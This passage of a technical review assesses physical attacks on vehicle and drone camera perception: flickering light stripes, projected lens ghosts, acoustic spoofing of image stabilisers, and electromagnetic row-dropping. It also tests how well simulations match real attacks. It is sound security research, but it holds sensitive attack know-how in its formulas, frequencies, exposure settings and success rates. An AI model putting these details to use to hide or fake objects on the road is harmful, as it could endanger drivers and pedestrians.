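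Colour was harder to model because red, green and blue lamps differ in strength, light of one colour leaks into the camera's other channels, and manufacturers keep their colour correction secret. Sayles and colleagues determined a range of colour errors by experiment and sampled from it at random while searching for a flicker pattern that would deceive the classifier. They also varied the viewpoint and the timing between lamp and shutter, so the pattern had to work wherever the stripes landed. The whole model is differentiable, so the search could follow gradients, which is not possible when the model works by deleting rows.

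In simulation, the stripes made a classifier label a coffee mug as perfume 99 per cent of the time. With a real mug, a real lamp and a phone camera, they succeeded in 84 per cent of 167 images at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72 per cent of 194 images at 1/750. These results are fairly close, but the simulation used a different mug, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the team imitated the two lighting conditions by changing the image's brightness. Success in simulation also varied widely between objects, falling to 35 per cent for getting a rifle labelled as binoculars, so the agreement for mugs may not hold for other objects. Sayles and colleagues also show a simulated and a real striped picture that look alike, and the classifier labelled both as a ping-pong ball.

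The model does explain why the attack fails at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second. The phone reads a new row about every 10 µs, so at that exposure each row averages the lamp's signal over the time it takes to read 400 rows, and stripes much thinner than 400 rows blur together. At 1/2000 of a second, each row averages the signal over the time it takes to read only 50 of the picture's 3,024 rows. Strong ambient light also weakens the stripes, and Sayles and colleagues expected such attacks mainly in dim or controlled indoor lighting.

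Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the same model outdoors in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*. They lit a traffic sign and filmed it with a camera from the hardware reference design of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. They note that earlier work had attacked single frames in controlled settings. A vehicle's camera records a sequence of frames in which the sign moves and grows. Unless the light adapts, the stripes shift across the sign and the classifier's output keeps changing.

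Their system achieved success rates of up to 94 per cent at producing a stable wrong reading of the sign. A second version, which aimed for a particular wrong reading, reached 97 per cent but required physical access to the victim's vehicle. Both figures concern the classifier that reads the sign. Guo and colleagues found a negligible effect on the detector that locates it, so these results do not update the 2021 figures for hidden objects. The results show that a pattern designed with this kind of model can work outdoors on a camera meant for vehicles.

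### Fitting the path from projector to picture

Projected images pass through more equipment than a flickering lamp's light does, and each stage changes them. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) measured the effect of these changes in *GhostImage*. Bright light that enters a lens at an angle can bounce between the glass elements and leave a faint patch, called a ghost, elsewhere in the picture. They used a projector as the light source, which let them put a small image inside the ghost.

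They first tried traffic signs without modelling the equipment. In the digital version, a program added the sign to a clean picture and rescaled the result so that its highest value was 1. In the physical version, the projector sent the same sign into a real camera. The table gives the share of attempts in which a classifier reported the intended sign, either against a plain background ("creating") or on top of a different printed sign ("altering").

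| Distance | Creating, digital | Creating, camera | Altering, digital | Altering, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 98% | 41% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 m | 98% | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 m | 80% | 34% | 67% | 34% |
| 4 m | 36% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
| 5 m | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0% |

At one and two metres, adding the projected sign digitally more than doubled the attack's apparent success. Other overlay simulations may also overstate success, although the size of the error may differ for laser bands because they only have to disrupt what is already there, whereas a projected sign has to keep its colours and shape to be recognisable.

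Man and colleagues then fitted a model of the whole path, which they call the projector-camera channel. They measured how much light reached the camera at different projector settings, and how bright the ghost was at each level. To capture automatic exposure, they watched a sheet of white paper grow darker in the picture as the projector grew brighter. Finally, they projected 100 random colours, compared them with the colours the camera recorded, and calculated the three-by-three matrix that best converted one set into the other. For a scene pixel x and a projected colour δ, the model gives

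y = γ(ρ I H δ/‖δ‖ + x), with γ = E/(I + E)

Here, I is the projector's light at the camera, E is the ambient light, H is the colour matrix and ρ is a fitted constant for the ghost's brightness. Dividing δ by its size ‖δ‖ leaves only its colour.

The factor γ represents the camera's exposure control. With the paper's example values of 300 lux for the room and 400 for the projector, γ is 300/700, or 0.43. A scene pixel of 120 would fall to about 51, even outside the ghost. A plain overlay omits this darkening. The colour matrix turns projected white into red, green and blue in the proportions 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, so the ghosts look bluish.

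With the channel model, a program could search for patterns that would still deceive the classifier after the projector and camera had distorted them. In emulation, the classifier identified these patterns as the intended sign every time at all five distances. With the real camera, it did so every time at one metre and somewhat less often farther away. These similar success rates are better evidence of the channel model's accuracy than the improvement from 41 to 100 per cent, because the new patterns were also designed with full knowledge of the classifier. However, when emulation predicts 100 per cent success, it cannot show which patterns are likely to fail with the real camera. The model also leaves out blur, which is plainly visible in the real ghosts.

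Tests by Man and colleagues only partly support their claim that the model can be used in other environments and with other cameras without refitting. On a second camera, success at one metre fell to 75 per cent, although that camera could also receive only coarser patterns and its automatic exposure was not working. Outdoors, they reused the laboratory model to alter a real stop sign from about four metres away. They succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts at dusk and 42.9 per cent at night, about 30 per cent below the laboratory result at that distance. They never succeeded at noon, when daylight measured about 40,000 lux. Even with the projector's full 400 lux from the one-metre example, γ would be 0.99 in that light, so the camera would hardly darken the scene.

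## Simulating the blur caused by sound acting on image stabilisers

Sound can make a camera's image stabiliser shift the lens or sensor during the exposure. This spreads the light from each point in the scene over several pixels without adding any light. To simulate the blur, a program calculates how far the image moved and averages the scene's pixel values along that path.

### How sound becomes false movement

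Stabilisers rely on accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure turning. Both contain a microscopic mass on springs that shifts when the camera moves. Sound at the mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate even when the camera is still.

The mass swings far too fast for a lens to follow, but the electronics read its position only at intervals, which turns the fast swing into a slow signal. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on drones that follow a moving target, gives the false frequency as f − n·fₛ, where f is the sound's frequency, fₛ is the number of readings per second and n is a whole number. With 100 readings and 1,001 swings a second, the mass is slightly further through its swing at each reading, so the readings trace a wave that repeats once a second. With exactly 1,000 swings a second, the mass is at the same point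 at every reading, so the sensor registers a constant movement.

The stabiliser then moves the lens or sensor to cancel this movement, and the image slides until the exposure ends. Ji and colleagues expect the same in a moving car, where the stabiliser would correct the real shaking properly but also add the false correction. The false reading is difficult to hold steady, however, because its direction depends on the timing between the sound and the readings. That timing drifts, so Li and colleagues had to keep correcting it.

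### From a false reading to a blurred picture

Ji and colleagues begin with the false camera motion, which consists of acceleration along three axes (sideways, vertical and forward) and rotation about each of them. They assume that the stabiliser makes an equal and opposite movement. Their model includes all three accelerations but only one rotation, roll, which is rotation about the direction of view. It leaves out turning left or right and tilting up or down because these would bring in parts of the scene that the original picture does not contain.

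The next step is to find the path of each pixel during the exposure time T:

- Linear blur moves every pixel the same distance in a straight line, f·a·T²/(2u), where f is the focal length, a is the false sideways or vertical acceleration and u is the distance to the object.
- Radial blur moves a pixel towards or away from the centre by p·r, where r is its distance from the centre and p = a·T²/(2u), with a now the false forward acceleration.
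- Rotational blur moves a pixel along an arc of length β·r, where β = ω·T, ω is the false roll speed and r is the distance from the centre of rotation.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the three types with a linear shift of 15 pixels, a p of 0.1 and a β of 3 degrees. The last two blur a point 400 pixels from the centre by 40 and about 21 pixels respectively, and leave the centre sharp.

Finally, the program divides the path into n equal steps and averages the original values at the resulting n + 1 points. If several kinds of motion occur together, it adds their displacements at each step before looking up the value.

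Take a row of pixels in which a thin bright post stands against a dark background:

40, 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 40, 40, 40, 40

If the image slides three pixels to the right, each new value is the average of the old value at that position and the three to its left. The first pixel of the post becomes (200 + 40 + 40 + 40)/4 = 80, and the whole row becomes:

40, 40, 40, 40, 80, 120, 120, 120, 80, 40

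The post is now five pixels wide instead of two, and its greatest difference from the background has fallen from 160 to 80. This leaves much weaker edges for a detector that relies on sharp outlines.

### How much blur a real stabiliser could cause

The linear formula gives surprisingly little blur for ordinary values. If the focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, the object is 10 metres away and the exposure lasts 1/100 of a second, a false acceleration of 10 metres per second squared (roughly that of gravity) moves the image by 0.05 pixels. A 15-pixel smear would need about 300 times that acceleration. Ji and colleagues limit the accelerations in their search to what an attacker could induce, but they give no figures for the limits.

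False turning is much more effective. In a test of range, Ji and colleagues made a phone's gyroscope register 0.5 radians per second. A false left or right turn at that rate would slide the image in the same example by about 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5 pixels, whatever the distance to the object. Real straight smears therefore probably come mostly from the turning that the model leaves out. The simulated picture may still look right, since both motions give nearly the same smear, but the acceleration assigned to it may be physically implausible. With an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, the same false turn would move the image by only half a pixel.

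The model also exposes all rows at once. A rolling-shutter camera starts exposing the lower rows after the image has begun to slide, so the picture would lean as well as blur. The webcam in the laser experiments would take about 33 milliseconds to read 720 rows. If the image slid 15 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure, it would slide about 50 pixels between the top row and the bottom one, unless the lens reached the end of its travel first.

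*Out of Sight, Out of Track* instead swings the image back and forth. The image slows down and reverses at each end of the swing, so more light collects there and an object gets a double edge. If the post in the example swings up to three pixels each way, averaging eight copies, with their shifts rounded to whole pixels, gives brightness values of 60, 100, 80, 80, 80, 80, 100, 60.

The calculation behind that model uses the frequency of the sound, which gives about 866 swings in an exposure of 1/30 of a second. But the stabiliser responds to the motion sensor's sampled readings, and Li and colleagues write that commercial sensors rarely take more than 1,000 readings a second. At that rate, the false signal is limited to 500 cycles a second, or about 17 per exposure. A steady false reading should produce the one-way smear of Ji and colleagues' model, while a fluctuating one may produce something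 closer to the double edge.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* includes a useful limit that Ji and colleagues' formulas lack. It caps the movement at 3 per cent of the image width, or about 38 pixels in a picture 1,280 pixels wide, because the lens can travel only so far. In one set of simulated tests, with the blur capped this way and optimised against the tracker, five pedestrian trackers lost between 5.9 and 13.9 points on HOTA, a tracking score out of 100.

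### Simulated attacks on driving images

Ji and colleagues took 200 random images from BDD100K and 200 from KITTI, another public collection of driving images. A search program tried different false motions on each image and used the detector's boxes and confidence scores to choose the next attempt, with a penalty for heavy blur. The search required no knowledge of the detector's inner workings. The targets were Faster R-CNN, Apollo's detector and three versions of YOLO.

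Hiding succeeded in 100 per cent of cases for every detector and class of object in both collections. The table gives the other success rates, with BDD100K first and KITTI second. "Chosen" means that the program aimed for a particular class, such as a bus.

| Detector | Create any object | Create a chosen object | Alter to any class | Alter to a chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 69.5 / 80.0% | 16.6 / 19.7% | 91.8 / 98.7% | 23.7 / 19.8% |
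| YOLOv4 | 93.0 / 91.5% | 34.3 / 31.6% | 98.1 / 97.2% | 32.3 / 28.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5 / 96.5% | 37.7 / 39.8% | 99.6 / 99.3% | 34.1 / 32.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.4 / 97.9% | 37.9 / 40.9% | 98.0 / 99.4% | 20.5 / 30.6% |
| Apollo | 91.2 / 96.0% | 40.2 / 46.2% | 67.0 / 73.1% | 16.6 / 18.3% |

Apollo appears to be the easiest detector to fool into seeing a chosen object, but its average omits traffic lights and stop signs, which it does not detect and which are hard to create. On the four classes that both detectors recognise, the average success rate on BDD100K is 46.4 per cent for YOLOv5 and 40.2 per cent for Apollo. The program created a car in 57.5 to 90.5 per cent of attempts, depending on the detector and collection, but a stop sign in only 0.5 to 16.5 per cent.

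The perfect hiding rate has limited meaning because enough blur will hide any object, and Ji and colleagues do not report how much they needed. They also do not give rates for random blur of the same strength, which would show how much the search contributed. The success rates varied little with scene, weather or image resolution, although attacks that create or alter objects were slightly less successful at night. But the simulation leaves out the longer exposures that a real camera uses at night, which would lengthen the smear.

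### The test in a moving car

For the physical test, Ji and colleagues mounted a Samsung S20, a phone with optical and digital stabilisers, in an Audi Q3 and placed an ultrasonic speaker about 10 centimetres from the phone. While driving at 20 to 30 km/h, they took a clear picture of the scene, calculated a suitable blur on a remote server and used sound to induce the false readings. They recorded five seconds of video for each attack, then ran Faster R-CNN on the resulting 12 videos, which contained 1,800 frames.

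| Scene | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | person, 98.1% | truck, 17.1% | car to bus, 81.4% |
| City crossroad | car, 100% | bus, 75.7% | car to boat, 54.4% |
| Tunnel | car, 100% | truck, 43.9% | traffic light to person, 15.0% |
| Campus road | car, 95.2% | person, 37.9% | car to person, 21.7% |
| Average | 98.3% | 43.7% | 43.1% |

Hiding worked almost as well as in simulation. For attacks with a chosen target class, the physical averages were higher than the simulated ones for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, which were 37.9 per cent for creating objects and 20.5 per cent for altering them. This does not mean that real blur is more effective, because the simulated figures average over many target classes, while each physical attack had one target that the researchers had picked. The simulated rates for the matching classes were 19.6 per cent for creating a truck, 30.9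 per cent for a bus and 65.0 per cent for a person. Compared with these, the physical rate was higher in two scenes and lower in the other two.

The rates also measure different things. A simulated success means the search found a blur that worked on that image. The physical rate is the share of frames in which a blur planned in advance worked as the car drove on. Frames from the same five seconds are very similar, so each column of the table is based on four trials rather than 600 independent ones. Ji and colleagues do not report how often the detector made the same errors on the road without sound. They show one scene with both simulated and real blur, and in both versions the detector found a bench that was not there. These results show that sound can disturb this phone badly enough to hide objects, but they are weak evidence that the model predicts which error will follow.

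### Blur taken from recordings

In *WIP*, Shamsi, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) derived the blur from drone videos instead of modelling the stabiliser. They exposed a drone to sound from a speaker or a pulsed laser, picked the blurriest frame of each video and used it to derive a blur for clean images. On two datasets for drone tasks, the blur reduced the average precision of a small YOLOv8 model by an average of 41.1 per cent.

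This method captures whatever the hardware did, including effects that Ji and colleagues' formulas omit. But it uses weak edges in the recorded frame to determine where to blur, and those also depend on what the drone was filming. The COCO results suggest another problem, because Faster R-CNN's score fell from 37.5 to about 31 at every speaker volume. Shamsi and colleagues acknowledge that they need a more precise way to confirm that they extracted the blur correctly.

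### A 2026 experiment without a stabiliser

In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) tested acoustic attacks with a newer detector, YOLO11, and much lower frequencies, up to 200 Hz. They fixed a Logitech webcam rigidly to a speaker and filmed 100 COCO pictures on a monitor, for three seconds at each frequency. The webcam has no stabiliser, but they suggest that the sound shook its autofocus lens, which is light and free to slide.

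In the two worst frequency bands, the detection rate fell by nearly 10 per cent and the average confidence by over 7 per cent. The model missed some objects, mislabelled others and detected a few that were not there. The detection rate is the share of the model's detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. Objects the model misses completely are not counted, so the figure may understate how many were hidden.

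The experiment did not reproduce the near-100 per cent rates of 2021, but it cannot show that those rates were wrong because it was not a replication. It used no stabiliser, did not search for the most harmful blur, and counted detections instead of successful attacks. It does suggest that shaking alone, even with the speaker attached to the camera, does far less damage than the optimised blur. Because the speaker touched the camera, the results cannot support the suggestion that low frequencies would make such attacks work from farther away.

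### Which driving cameras the model applies to

Ji and colleagues' blur model applies only if a motion sensor controls a moving part of the camera. Many drones meet this condition because a gyroscope steers the camera mount. Li and colleagues made a commercial drone switch or lose its target in 95.5 per cent of physical trials. It is less clear whether cars meet the condition. Ji and colleagues write that stabilisers with motion sensors are common in autonomous vehicles, but they cite a Honeywell page titled "Inertial measurement unit", and a car can use such a unit for navigation without connecting it to a camera.

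Northeastern Global News' *There are ghosts in your machine*, a university article about the work of Kevin Fu, one of Ji's co-authors, says that most modern cameras, including those in autonomous cars, have optical stabilisation. Ji's paper is more cautious, concluding that "it's not clear what products today are at risk", and its authors had not tested a vehicle's built-in camera.

In a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) distinguish lenses in a fixed position from adjustable ones. They gave both acoustic attacks they assessed the lowest of five risk ratings, partly because the attacks worked only within about 10 centimetres. They also describe smartphones as unrealistic hardware for testing vehicle cameras. Ji and colleagues induced false gyroscope readings from more than a metre away, but ran their driving tests at about 10 centimetres.

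Even a stabilised camera may not produce all three kinds of blur. A stabiliser that only shifts a lens sideways cannot cause radial or rotational blur. Software that steadies video by comparing frames, without a motion sensor, has no sensor readings for the sound to falsify. A talk description from AutoSens, a conference on vehicle sensors, presents five-axis optical stabilisation as an innovation for car cameras, which suggests that it was not yet standard. The supplier justifies it by saying that vibration and bumps already blur the pictures from cameras on moving cars.

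## How closely simulated images match paired recordings of real attacks

For attacks that use laser light or sound, researchers have mostly compared simulated attacks on some scenes with real attacks on others, or shown one or two pairs of pictures that look alike. The evidence for colour strips is better because Zhang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with and without interference, then tried to reproduce each fault in software.

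### The paired recordings

They picked 100 photographs at random from COCO's test set, showed each on a 4K monitor, and photographed the screen with a camera module connected to a Raspberry Pi. They first took two clean raw images of each photograph in quick succession. They then turned on the interference and adjusted it to produce an average of 3 strips per image, then 6, then 15. This gave them 200 clean raw images and 300 attacked ones.

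Liao and colleagues reused these recordings and describe the three levels as 1 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 20 strips. They also give the middle level an average of 6, which is impossible if every image in it has at least 7. They used the same ranges to set the severity of their simulated driving images, so if they spread the numbers evenly, their "moderate" images would average 9.5 strips, more than 1.5 times the average of 6 for moderate real attacks.

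The other collections of real ESIA images are less suited to checking a row-drop simulator. For *GlitchHiker*, Jiang and colleagues showed 100 BDD100K driving photographs on a monitor and recorded them with a Raspberry Pi camera and two dashboard cameras, usually with a single strip of varying position and width. They also attacked a dashboard camera mounted in a vehicle, but only as a demonstration. The 93 scenes in the rainbow study contain no lost rows to recover. The 94 pairs from the bridge show a real street, but the camera's board output processed images, so a row-drop simulation would first have to estimate the raw values.

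### Recovering the lost rows

To copy a real fault, Zhang and colleagues subtract the attacked raw image from the clean one and use the edges of the strips to work out which rows the receiver lost. They then use the simulator to delete those rows from the clean image and compare the result with the attacked photograph.

Missing an edge would be much worse than misplacing one. In the earlier example, the edges lay at rows 100, 158, 298 and 376. If the program put the second edge one row too low, about one row would have the wrong colours. If it missed that edge, it would take the other three to mark one purple strip from row 100 to row 298 and another from row 376 to the bottom. Purple and normal colours would then be swapped everywhere below row 158 in the simulated picture.

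The program can also make errors when several adjacent rows are lost, because the edges do not show how many are missing. If the receiver lost eleven adjacent rows, the program would recover only one, and everything below would be ten rows too low in the simulated picture. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often such errors occurred, but the high similarity scores suggest they were rare.

### Similarity before and after demosaicing

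The table gives the average SSIM for each comparison. The raw figures are approximate.

| Images compared | Raw | After demosaicing |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean photographs | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Real attack and simulation with the recovered rows | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Real attack and simulation with random rows | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Real attack and clean photograph | 0.5 | below 0.67 |

Before demosaicing, the simulation resembles the real attack about as closely as two clean photographs resemble each other, but after demosaicing the resemblance is weaker than between clean photographs. Using the recovered rows instead of random ones raises the similarity score by 0.13, which closes about two-thirds of the gap to the score for clean pairs.

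An earlier version of the paper, *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), attributes the lower score to noise that the attack adds to the raw image and that demosaicing then amplifies. It also reports that the score fell as the number of strips rose. The SSIM averages in the table are the same in both versions, so they count as one result.

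Measurements from the 2026 detection study support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues covered sensors to block all light and compared the pixel readings with and without interference. On average, the median reading in each image rose only from 16.1 to 18.3, but the highest reading rose from 50.5 to 679.8 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 40.4. The interference therefore left most pixels almost unchanged and severely disturbed a few.

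Demosaicing spreads these errors. In the earlier example, a pixel under a red filter had green neighbours of 90, 100, 110 and 100, so its own green value became 100. If interference raises one of the neighbours at 100 to 680, the average becomes 245. The bad reading also enters the averages for the other pixels around it, which turns one wrong value into a coloured speck. A simulator could probably match the real pictures more closely by adding such noise before deleting any rows. The recordings from covered sensors might supply this noise, since Zhang and colleagues have published their code and the non-sensitive part of their data.

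The real and simulated raw images went through the same demosaicing program, so the score of 0.80 does not measure how well the simulated processing matches a camera's own ISP.

### Variation between sensors and attack settings

Zhang and colleagues repeated the raw comparison while varying the interference and the sensor. Simulations with the recovered rows averaged between 0.84 and 0.96, and those with random rows between 0.32 and 0.75. As they raised the interference power through three levels, the recovered-row average fell from 0.96 to 0.93 to 0.89, and the standard deviation grew from 0.02 to 0.10. This loss of accuracy also fits the noise explanation, because the simulator copies only the lost rows.

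The results give three different averages for the default setting (0.84, 0.89 and 0.91), so differences of a few hundredths between settings mean little. The default sensor was the OV5647, which Jiang and colleagues also used for most of their analysis.

| Sensor | Recovered rows | Random rows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 (three results) | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
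| IMX219 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| IMX378 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| IMX708 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Knowing the rows helped much less on the IMX708. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why, but the attack may have produced fewer or narrower strips on this sensor, in which case even a badly placed simulation would match most of the image. Scores on the IMX708 also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for recovered rows and 0.18 for random ones.

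Several averages are higher than the 0.9 for clean pairs, so 0.9 cannot be the upper limit for every setting. Without a clean-pair score for each sensor, it is hard to tell whether the 0.84 on the IMX219 comes from a poorer simulation or a noisier sensor.

All four sensors sent their data to a Raspberry Pi, so the comparison covers sensors with different pixels and noise levels but not receivers that handle damaged rows differently.

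### What the random baseline measures

The gap between 0.9 and 0.5 mainly measures how much it helps to know where the fault is, although Zhang and colleagues present it as evidence that their method is better than a random one. Both simulations use the same algorithm, and the only difference is that one starts from rows recovered from the real photograph.

A randomly placed strip can be entirely realistic, since a real attacker who does not time the interference cannot choose where the strips land either. SSIM still gives a lower score when the simulated strips are in different places from those in the paired recording. On raw images, the random simulation scored no better than the clean photograph, which has no strips.

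A physically correct simulation could score worse than no simulation if its strips are in the wrong place. Suppose strips cover a fifth of the real picture, and a simulator places strips over a random fifth of its own. Ignoring the small upward shift, 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of rows will be discoloured in one picture but not the other. The clean photograph will differ from the real picture in only 20 per cent of rows.

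The high score for recovered rows supports the narrower claim that, once a fault's location is known, deleting the affected rows from a clean image reproduces most of the fault's appearance. It does not show that the simulator can predict how many rows an attack will destroy, or which ones, so it is no evidence that the rows researchers choose for ordinary driving images are realistic.

A better test of realism would give several simulators the same recovered rows. Channel replacement and the fixed colour rule could each produce strips in the right places, and comparing their scores with those of the physical model of row dropping would show how much that model adds. Liao and colleagues matched the number and position of the real strips when they checked channel replacement, but they compared detector performance and did not report SSIM. Researchers could test the choice of rows by comparing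 the numbers, heights and spacing of strips across many unpaired real and simulated images.

### Errors that SSIM can miss

For each pair of patches x and y, SSIM is

(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ measures how far the two patches vary together, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by values near zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches.

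The formula is very sensitive to lost rows in raw data. The grey surface from the earlier example has raw values of 60 in red, 120 in green and 80 in blue. A two-by-two block has 80 and 120 in its upper row and 120 and 60 in its lower row. If one row is lost, the block in the same place has 120 and 60 in its upper row and 80 and 120 in its lower row. The high and low values have swapped places, so σₓᵧ is negative and the score falls sharply. Demosaicing removes this fine grid, which is probably one reason random rows score higher in the finished pictures.

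Colour errors in a finished picture may affect the SSIM score much less. Researchers often calculate SSIM on greyscale copies, and Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they did. With the usual greyscale weights, the original grey patch has a brightness of 120, and the purple that row dropping produces, (240, 70, 180), has a brightness of about 133. The brightness part of the formula would give this pair a score above 0.99, and would do the same for that purple and the pinker (255, 70, 255) of the fixed colour rule. However, Jiang and colleagues found that a detector was sensitive to colour differences between real and simulated strips.

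Averaging over the whole picture also hides small errors that matter for driving. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers about 0.1 per cent of a 1280 × 720 image. If the real attack erased the pedestrian but the simulation did not, the average SSIM would fall by only about 0.001.

Other measures could catch some of these errors. In their study of CCD cameras, Köhler and colleagues compared attacked and normal frames using multi-scale SSIM, the overall difference between pixel values, and a related quality index. They were measuring the effect of different signal frequencies rather than checking a simulator, but the same approach would work for paired recordings. A separate measure of colour difference would be especially useful for purple strips.

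### Photographing a monitor instead of a street

Using a monitor is a more reasonable shortcut for ESIA than for attacks with light. The receiver loses rows after the sensor has recorded the scene, so whether the light came from a road or a screen should make little difference to the fault. The monitor also keeps the scene still, which the subtraction method requires, but it changes the picture in which the fault appears.

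A screen's grid of coloured dots can combine with the sensor's grid to produce ripples of false colour. The screen's backlight may also flicker and leave faint bands in a rolling-shutter image. These effects and ordinary sensor noise may explain why two clean photographs of the same screen score 0.9 instead of 1.

A monitor also shows a narrower range of brightness than a real road. White on a typical monitor is about a thousand times brighter than black, while low sun or headlights at night can produce much greater contrast. Where the original camera overexposed the sky, the monitor shows plain white, which the second camera may record without overexposure. The recordings therefore barely test how lost rows look when parts of the raw image are saturated.

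The scene on the screen is still, whereas a camera taking 30 frames a second on a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 46 centimetres between frames. Filler rows from a neighbouring frame would therefore show the scene from a different place. The monitor is also flat, so every object on it is at the same distance and equally in focus. Neither the sensors nor the Raspberry Pi came from a vehicle's built-in camera system.

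The bridge study gives some idea of how much it matters whether the recordings show a screen or a street. Zhang and colleagues ran three detectors on their 94 street pairs and on 85 pairs from the *GlitchHiker* monitor recordings. At least three people annotated each set, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The table gives mean average precision, in per cent, for detectors trained only on COCO.

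| Detector | Street, clean | Street, attacked | Monitor, clean | Monitor, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 16.0 | 10.9 | 25.4 | 16.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 26.9 | 21.0 | 28.5 | 26.8 |
| Co-DETR | 31.6 | 26.8 | 32.4 | 31.8 |

YOLOv8 lost 22 per cent of its score on the street images but only 6 per cent on the monitor images. Co-DETR, a newer transformer-based detector, lost 15 and 2 per cent respectively. Faster R-CNN lost slightly more on the monitor images, where its errors were mostly false detections instead of missed cars. The attack made it miss 78 cars and falsely detect 2 in the street images, but miss 12 and falsely detect 45 in the monitor images.

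The monitor may not have caused these differences. The bridge camera pointed down at the road, so people and cars appeared small, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why Faster R-CNN missed so many. The two sets also came from different attack equipment.

The pattern changed again after Zhang and colleagues trained the detectors further on clean images from each set. The attack then caused at least one error by Faster R-CNN in 28 per cent of street images and 41 per cent of monitor images. The figures were 60 and 61 per cent for YOLOv8, and 5 and 7 per cent for Co-DETR, or five street images and six monitor images. Zhang and colleagues do not describe keeping any scenes out of the training, so it may have included clean versions of the attacked pictures, which would make the detectors look more robust than they are. To isolate the effect of the monitor, researchers would need to photograph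 the same scenes both directly and on a screen, with the same camera and the same lost rows.

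## Whether detectors fail in the same way on simulated and real attacks

Two teams have directly tested whether simulated attacks affect perception models as real ones do, both using colour strips. Each ran a set of models on real attack images and on simulated copies of them, then compared the scores. Neither team found a statistically significant difference, and both concluded that the effects are much the same. The scores follow similar patterns, but the tests were too weak to rule out differences that could matter, and average scores cannot show whether a detector missed the same objects in both sets of images.

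### The two comparisons

Liao and colleagues used channel replacement to copy the strips in each of the 300 real attack images. They then ran 12 detectors on the real and simulated images, from older designs such as YOLOv3 and RetinaNet to transformer-based ones such as DINO and Co-DETR. They calculated how much the attack lowered each detector's mAP at each of the three attack levels. They compared the drops on the two sets of images with a t-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the values.

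Zhang and colleagues simulated the strips by deleting the rows they had recovered from each real image. They list 11 detectors and 11 instance segmentation models, which outline each object pixel by pixel. They compared mAP scores instead of drops in mAP. For this they used a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. They made the reference labels by running Co-DETR and the segmentation model Mask2Former on the images and correcting the results by hand. They also tested both models, so the labels may favour them, but probably about equally on real and simulated images.

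The table gives the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference.

| Comparison | Score | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, detection | mAP50 | 0.876 | 0.493 | 0.491 |
| | mAP75 | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.373 |
| | mAP50:95 | 0.950 | 0.704 | 0.896 |
| Zhang and colleagues, detection | mAP50 | 0.148 | 0.189 | 0.094 |
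| | mAP75 | 0.767 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| | mAP50:95 | 0.293 | 0.101 | 0.108 |
| Zhang and colleagues, segmentation | mAP50 | 0.238 | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| | mAP75 | 0.369 | 0.137 | 0.166 |
| | mAP50:95 | 0.305 | 0.174 | 0.174 |

Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these 27 values is.

The two papers do not confirm each other independently, because they use the same real images, and any peculiarity of the monitor, the camera or the interference would affect both. Youqian Zhang, Xinwei Zhai and Eugene Fu worked on both papers, and six of the detectors appear in both. The higher p-values in Liao and colleagues' paper do not show that channel replacement is the more accurate method. A p-value depends on the number of models and the spread of their scores as well as the size of the gap, and the teams used different sets of models and different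 tests.

The two simulators also colour neutral surfaces differently. Both passed, so either the colour inside a strip has little effect on average scores, or the tests could not detect its effect. Testing a deliberately poor simulator, such as one that draws plain grey bars in the same places, would help to settle this. If it also passed, passing would be weak evidence of realism. Neither team reports such a baseline for detector scores.

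### Why a high p-value does not establish equality

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a p-value can be evidence against the assumption of no difference but never for it, because the calculation starts from that assumption. A high p-value means that the data would be unsurprising if the two sets were equal, but the same data might be just as unsurprising if the sets differed moderately. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers who want a non-significant result can therefore almost always get one by using a small enough sample.

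Liao and colleagues used 600 images in their comparison, but each t-test had only 12 values on each side, one per detector. More images would make those values more precise but would not add any.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. With 12 values per group and the usual 0.05 threshold, an unpaired t-test has 80 per cent power only if the true difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. A table in *Statistical Inferences Using Effect Sizes in Human Endothelial Function Research* gives the same group size for a difference of 1.21 standard deviations.

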